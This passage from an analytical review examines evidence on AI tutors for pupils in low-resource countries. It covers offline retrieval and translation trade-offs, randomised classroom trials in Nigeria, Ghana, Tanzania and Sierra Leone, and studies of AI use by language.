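The tutor can search documents stored on the computer, and pupils can choose one of four levels of explanation, from "Simple English" to "Technical". In a pilot with 120 students and nine instructors, the tutor typically answered short questions in one to three seconds, and the longest delay was about 43 seconds. Most users were satisfied, and low ratings mostly came from people who had to wait. Walusimbi and colleagues relied on logs, observation and feedback, and did not measure learning gains. The pilot is good evidence that such a tutor can run on old computers, but it provides little evidence about whether the tutor's answers were right.

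Retrieval would make the delays worse, because these machines process long prompts slowly. Five passages of 4,000 characters each come to about 5,000 tokens in English. If an old computer reads 100 tokens a second, the pupil waits 50 seconds before the answer begins. Fewer and shorter passages would reduce the wait but are more likely to leave out the paragraph the pupil needs.

The index itself takes little storage, and schools would not have to build it. *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor* (2025) describes an offline system that builds its index in advance, so a ministry could do the OCR and indexing on powerful computers and send the results to schools on a memory stick. A 300-page book with 2,000 characters a page would make about 150 passages. With 1,024 four-byte numbers per passage, the index would take up about 0.6 MB.

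Adding a translator takes up more memory. By the estimates Lelièvre and colleagues used, a phone with 4 GB of memory can hold about 3.2 billion parameters. Loading the 0.8-billion-parameter translator would leave room for a tutor of at most 2.4 billion parameters. The phone could instead load one model at a time, but the pupil would wait longer.

### Choosing a remedy

Take a pupil in Tanzania who asks a science question in Kiswahili and gets a poor answer. The right remedy depends on what went wrong, which a teacher can often find out by changing one thing at a time:

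| Problem | How to recognise it | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Language failure | The model answers correctly when asked in English | A model with better Kiswahili, or translation both ways |
| Missing fact | The answer is wrong in both languages but right when the prompt includes the textbook page | Retrieval |
| Syllabus mismatch | The answer is true but uses a different term or method from the textbook | Retrieval, with the country, grade and syllabus edition in the prompt |
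| Unsuitable reading level | The content is right but the pupil cannot follow it | Instructions about the level, with a sample explanation from the pupil's own book |

Prompting a model to write at a given reading level may not be enough for young children, since even larger models struggled to write for the early grades in *EduAdapt*. For common topics, a large model could draft explanations in advance for teachers to correct. An offline tutor would then only have to find the right explanation.

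The best remedy also depends on how common each problem is. Suppose a strong model answers 60 of 100 Kiswahili questions well. The other 40 answers consist of 16 language failures, 10 with missing facts, 8 syllabus mismatches and 6 at the wrong reading level. In English, the model would avoid the language failures and answer 76 questions well. If translation preserves 81% of those good answers, about 62 remain, a gain of only two. If retrieval finds the right passage 70% of the time and does no harm elsewhere, it fixes about 13 of the 18 missing facts and syllabus mismatches, for a total of 73.

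Now suppose a weaker model answers only 30 questions well because it has 46 language failures, with the other problems unchanged. Translation again gives about 62 good answers, but the gain is now 32. Retrieval gives at most 43, and probably fewer, because the model must also understand the Kiswahili passages.

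## What classroom trials and usage data show

A weakness found by a benchmark harms pupils only if it comes up in their lessons and nobody corrects it. A model that knows little about Kiswahili letter-sounds does no harm in an English lesson, and a teacher who notices a wrong term can correct it. Benchmarks also leave out power cuts and pupils who never open the app. School trials reflect all of these factors, so they are the best evidence on whether AI tools help pupils learn, but they are much weaker evidence about domain shift.

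### After-school English in Edo State

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial for the World Bank in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State. First-year senior pupils, typically aged 15, at nine public secondary schools with computer labs were offered an after-school programme. About half volunteered. A lottery gave 657 volunteers a place and put the other 671 in a control group, which had only its usual lessons.

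The programme ran for six weeks in June and July 2024, with two 90-minute sessions a week. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, on topics from the national English syllabus. Each session began with a prepared prompt that told the model to act as a tutor instead of supplying answers. The prompts used names and customs from southern Nigeria. Teachers, who had three days of training, kept pupils on task but did not teach the topic.

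Both groups then took a paper test, mostly on English, with some questions on AI and digital skills. Researchers usually express gains in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. A gain of 0.24 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The figures in the last column give more weight to pupils who resemble those missing from the results.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Effect, reweighted for missing pupils (SD) |
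|---|---|---|
| English | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Digital skills | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Whole test | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| School's own end-of-year English exam | 0.21 | 0.13 |

De Simone and colleagues equate the English gain with a year and a half of ordinary schooling. The figure is high partly because, by the same comparison, a typical school year in Nigeria adds only about 0.16 SD.

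The main weakness is that only 64% of the programme group and 50% of the control group took the final test. The main analysis covers 654 of the original 1,328 pupils. The programme would look better than it was if the stronger control pupils were the ones who stayed away, and worse if the weaker ones did.

The paper reports that even under worst-case assumptions the English effect lies between 0.20 and 0.24 SD, but this range looks far too narrow. The method drops the highest scorers from the group with fewer missing pupils until both groups have the same share missing, then repeats this with the lowest scorers. Reducing the share of programme pupils with test scores from 64% to 50% means dropping about 22% of those who took the test. If scores follow a normal curve, that moves the group's average by nearly 0.4 SD in each direction, for a range of about −0.1 to 0.6. The paper's school-by-school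 calculation could narrow this range, but hardly to 0.20–0.24. In a World Bank review under the same title, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code and reproduced every table and figure, so the narrow range is not a misprint, but they did not assess the choice of method.

The school exam could help settle this. Most of the 1,328 pupils presumably sat it, including many who skipped the researchers' test, but the analysis uses only 636 of their marks.

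The result also depends heavily on one school, which supplied about a third of the pupils in the analysis. The effect on the whole test is 0.31 SD across all nine schools but 0.16 SD without that one. De Simone and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and does not usually halve it. By rough arithmetic, the effect at that school was about 0.6 SD.

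Even if the gain was real, it may not have come from the model, because the programme group also had up to 18 extra hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues think extra time with a teacher explains little of the gain, because tutoring usually has small effects in large groups. They suggest that a future trial add a group tutored by teachers without technology.

The trial avoided most of the weaknesses that benchmarks have found. The pupils worked in English, the model's best language, and on grammar and writing more than local facts. The prompts had already been adapted to the syllabus and the region. The trial is a good test of a carefully prepared programme, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a pupil types a question in Edo or Yoruba.

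### Maths on WhatsApp in Ghana

Pupils in the Ghanaian trial of Rori had a phone for an hour a week to study maths on their own with the WhatsApp tutor, which is also the source of the AMMORE answers. De Simone and colleagues cite an effect of 0.36 SD compared with pupils who had no access. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha, citing the same research team, give an effect of 0.26 SD after six months among 1,035 pupils. The two figures may come from different drafts or analyses. Either effect would be large for a programme this cheap to run.

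However, much of Rori was not a language model. In early 2024, the year the results came out, it asked maths questions with stored answers and still marked replies using fixed rules. Those answers don't depend on the text a model was trained on. Neither summary of the trial gives the share of Rori's messages that a model wrote, so it would be wrong to credit the whole gain to generative AI. The trial therefore supports giving pupils structured practice on a phone, but it is weak evidence about how well language models serve Ghanaian pupils.

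### A Swahili-speaking robot in Tanzania

*A Tale of Two Tutors* (Rutatola, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in Swahili, a low-resource language. GPT-3.5 wrote the speech of a small humanoid robot that taught place value (the 3 in 1,324 stands for hundreds) to third and fourth graders in five Tanzanian public schools. Ordinary software picked the numbers and the digit to ask about, and the model introduced the topic, worded the questions and gave feedback.

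In early trials the model often called the ones column *kitengo*, which means a unit in the sense of a department, instead of the correct *mamoja*. The researchers corrected the terminology by adding a short English–Swahili dictionary of the lesson's terms to the prompt. Some output was still wrong or incomprehensible, but they did not count how often. The speech software also mispronounced *thamani* ("value"), a word the lesson needed.

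The average score of the 26 pupils rose from 5.4 out of 10 before the session to 7.5 after it. There was no control group, and the pupils had just practised the same kind of question with the robot, so some would probably have improved after any extra practice. The reported effect size (0.88, where 1 is the maximum) leaves out pupils whose scores did not change. The published statistics imply that nine of the 26 scored the same both times, and including them would lower the figure to about 0.71. The results also exclude four more pupils who could not finish because of technical problems, including unstable connections and power cuts.

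This study shows that a weakness of the kind benchmarks measure can appear in a lesson, and that it has a simple fix. It does not show how much the wrong word would have harmed the pupils' learning, because it had no comparison group taught without the dictionary.

### Gemini in Sierra Leone, and weaker results elsewhere

The newest large trial took place in a low-income country, which is rare in this research. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms at 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Google ran the trial with Fab AI and registered the design in advance. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms were to use Gemini's Guided Learning, which asks questions and gives hints instead of answers, in half of their maths lessons.

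Scores in the classrooms using Gemini rose by 0.26 SD more than in the others. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or very large. Pupils used Gemini within their normal maths lessons, so extra teaching time is a less likely explanation than in Edo. The study also lost fewer pupils than the one in Edo. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record trials, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and 1,423 in the panel researchers could follow throughout. Google has an interest in a good result for its own product, so a repeat by an independent team would be stronger evidence than another trial by the company.

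Results in other middle-income countries are more modest. Srinivasan and Twinomugisha describe a trial in 178 Brazilian public schools in which automated essay marking led pupils to write 32% more practice essays and raised their marks by 0.09 SD. That study dates from 2021, before chatbots were common. In Delhi, lesson plans made with generative AI only marginally improved pupils' knowledge of careers and their confidence. De Simone and colleagues cite a short trial in Türkiye in which a chatbot could harm later learning if pupils relied on it too heavily, though prompts designed to protect learning gave better results.

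Pupils may also barely use the tool. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading platform that set aside time for children to use it. Among those working without a human tutor, nearly half never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from a human tutor added only one to four minutes. A null result in such a trial would not mean that the model was bad at teaching, since the children would have barely used it.

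### Why a positive trial does not rule out domain shift

These trials compare pupils who had an AI tool with pupils who had their usual schooling. Domain shift is a different comparison, between how well the tool works for these pupils and how well it would work if it suited them as it suits pupils in rich countries:

trial effect = learning with the tool − learning in usual lessons

cost of domain shift = learning with a tool that fits equally well − learning with the actual tool

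Suppose pupils in a Ghanaian school gain 0.05 SD in a term of usual lessons and 0.30 SD with a chatbot, but would gain 0.45 SD if the chatbot handled their language and syllabus as well as it handles American ones. A trial comparing the chatbot with usual lessons would show a benefit of 0.25 SD, but its data would not show the 0.15 SD that pupils lose to domain shift.

Comparing gains across countries does not show how well language models suit the pupils in each. *One Click Away* followed pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Those assigned to Khanmigo, an AI tutor built into the Khan Academy practice website, gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about as much as pupils gain from Khan Academy practice without AI. The Sierra Leone trial found more than three times that gain in eight weeks. But the trials used different products and tests, and the Tennessee pupils used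 Khanmigo in remedial maths sessions that their schools already ran every day. It is also easier for a tool to improve on usual lessons when pupils learn little from them, even if the tool suits those pupils badly.

### A trial that would measure it

A better design would randomise pupils between two versions of the same tutor, one running an ordinary model and the other running that model with an adaptation, such as further training in Kiswahili or retrieval from the Tanzanian textbook. Everything else (the app, teachers, hours and devices) would stay the same, and neither pupils nor markers would know who had which version. A third group with usual lessons would show whether either version helped pupils more than those lessons alone.

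The difference between the two versions measures how much the adaptation helps pupils. If the adaptation corrects only part of the mismatch, that difference probably understates the harm from domain shift. A zero difference could mean either that the mismatch does not matter in class or that the adaptation failed, as when extra training in Wolof made models worse at following instructions. The researchers should therefore have teachers rate both versions' answers blind before the trial starts, and go ahead only if the adapted version is clearly better.

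If giving a language-model tutor the local textbook produced a clear gain in Tanzania, the gain might not be due to domain shift, because a textbook could improve a tutor anywhere. To check, researchers could run a matching trial in Tennessee, with and without the textbook used there. A larger gain in Tanzania would be better evidence of a mismatch with the training data, though differences between the textbooks could also contribute.

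A trial comparing two versions of a tutor has to be large, because their effects on scores will differ less than those of a tutor and no tutor. With the precision of the Sierra Leone trial, researchers would need about 500 classrooms for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD. Randomising individual pupils is much cheaper, because about 800 pupils in each group would be enough if an earlier test explains half of the variation in scores. However, each pupil would need a separate device, because pairs sharing a screen, as in Edo, would have to use the same version. Researchers could also switch versions by topic, so that a pupil learns fractions with one and decimals with the other. This would reduce the number of pupils needed, because each pupil's results with one version could be compared with their results with the other.

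### Language and national AI use

Poor performance in a language might also keep people from using AI at all. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tested this with Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries and economies. In 2025 the average share was 9.9% in countries whose main language is low-resource and 21.3% in the rest.

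Most of that gap is associated with other differences between the countries. After Misra and colleagues controlled for income per person, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, 2.1 of the 11.4 percentage points remained. Their model predicts that the share of users would be 12.1% instead of 10.0% if language were no obstacle. They describe the actual share as about 20% lower, though these figures make it 17% lower.

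The estimate is fragile, with a 95% interval from 4% to 38%. Two of the four methods tried gave intervals that just include zero, as did the main method on the 2024 data. The weighting relies on the few better-resourced countries that resemble the low-resource ones, which together provide as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries. The controls leave out literacy, schooling and the price of mobile data, all of which could affect AI use and differ between the two groups.

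The classification is also rough, because it assigns each country a single language. Nigeria counts as high-resource, presumably because its official language is English, while Ghana and South Africa, where schools also widely use English, count as low-resource. The paper lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language but labels Indonesia low-resource. Misra and colleagues report that other classification rules gave similar or larger gaps, which is some reassurance.

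The usage study concludes that language is an independent barrier and that better training data is "the only solution". The first conclusion is plausible but not established. The study cannot support the second because it did not measure how well models work in any language. A stronger test would follow one country over time and check whether use rose after a model improved sharply in that country's main language. The figures also cover working-age adults, so they provide little evidence about what happens in classrooms.

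### The work of making AI fit

People who do use AI may have to work harder to make it useful to them, a burden that Oyemike and colleagues call "alignment debt". They surveyed 411 adult users in Kenya and Nigeria about it. Besides the cultural and linguistic problems that about half described, 43.1% of those whose answers could be classified reported slow responses or needing a stronger connection, 33.8% reported wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, and 14.0% had trouble writing prompts that the system interpreted correctly.

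Most users check what AI tells them, usually on Google. Among those who reported wrong or unsupported answers, 91.5% checked, compared with 80.8% of the others. Of people with connection problems, 80.7% checked, compared with 87.2% of those without. That difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible because checking relies on the same poor connection.

The paper stresses that every user it could classify had at least one such problem. This follows from the method, since the researchers could classify only users who had chosen a problem from the list. The survey also did not measure how much time or money the extra work required.

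The respondents were better able to cope than most pupils. About 85% had tertiary education, and four in five used AI every day. A nine-year-old who hears *kitengo* from a robot has no reason to doubt it and probably no way to look it up. In a school, the teacher would have to check it and may not have time.

### Scarce teachers and unequal gains

The case for using imperfect tools is strongest where pupils get almost no individual help. Rutatola and colleagues cite rural Tanzanian schools with as many as 133 pupils per teacher, and just over half of pupils failed mathematics in the 2023 primary leaving examination. For a child in such a class, a tutor that sometimes picks the wrong word may be far better than never getting a turn with the teacher. The gains in Edo and Sierra Leone, though uncertain, also support using these tools. Holding a tool back until it works as well in Kiswahili as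 in English could deprive these children of several years of help.

A tool can help all pupils and still widen the gaps between them. In Edo, pupils who had scored one standard deviation above average on an earlier exam gained about 0.46 SD on the whole test, while those one standard deviation below gained about 0.16 SD, so the gap between them grew by about 0.30 SD. Better-off pupils also gained more than poorer ones. De Simone and colleagues think this may be because many of the poorer pupils had hardly used a computer before. In the Rori trial, by contrast, the effect was particularly strong for pupils who had started behind their grade level. This may be because weak readers find Rori's short questions on a phone easier than an open conversation with Copilot.

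Both patterns could come from reading ability or familiarity with the device, so neither is evidence that the model itself worked worse for some pupils. Uneven model quality could add to these gaps, because schools that can run only a small offline model often teach in languages such as Kiswahili, where small models are weakest. The Edo analysis broke its results down by sex, wealth and earlier marks, but not by the language pupils spoke at home. Future trials could record home language with one extra question on the enrolment form.
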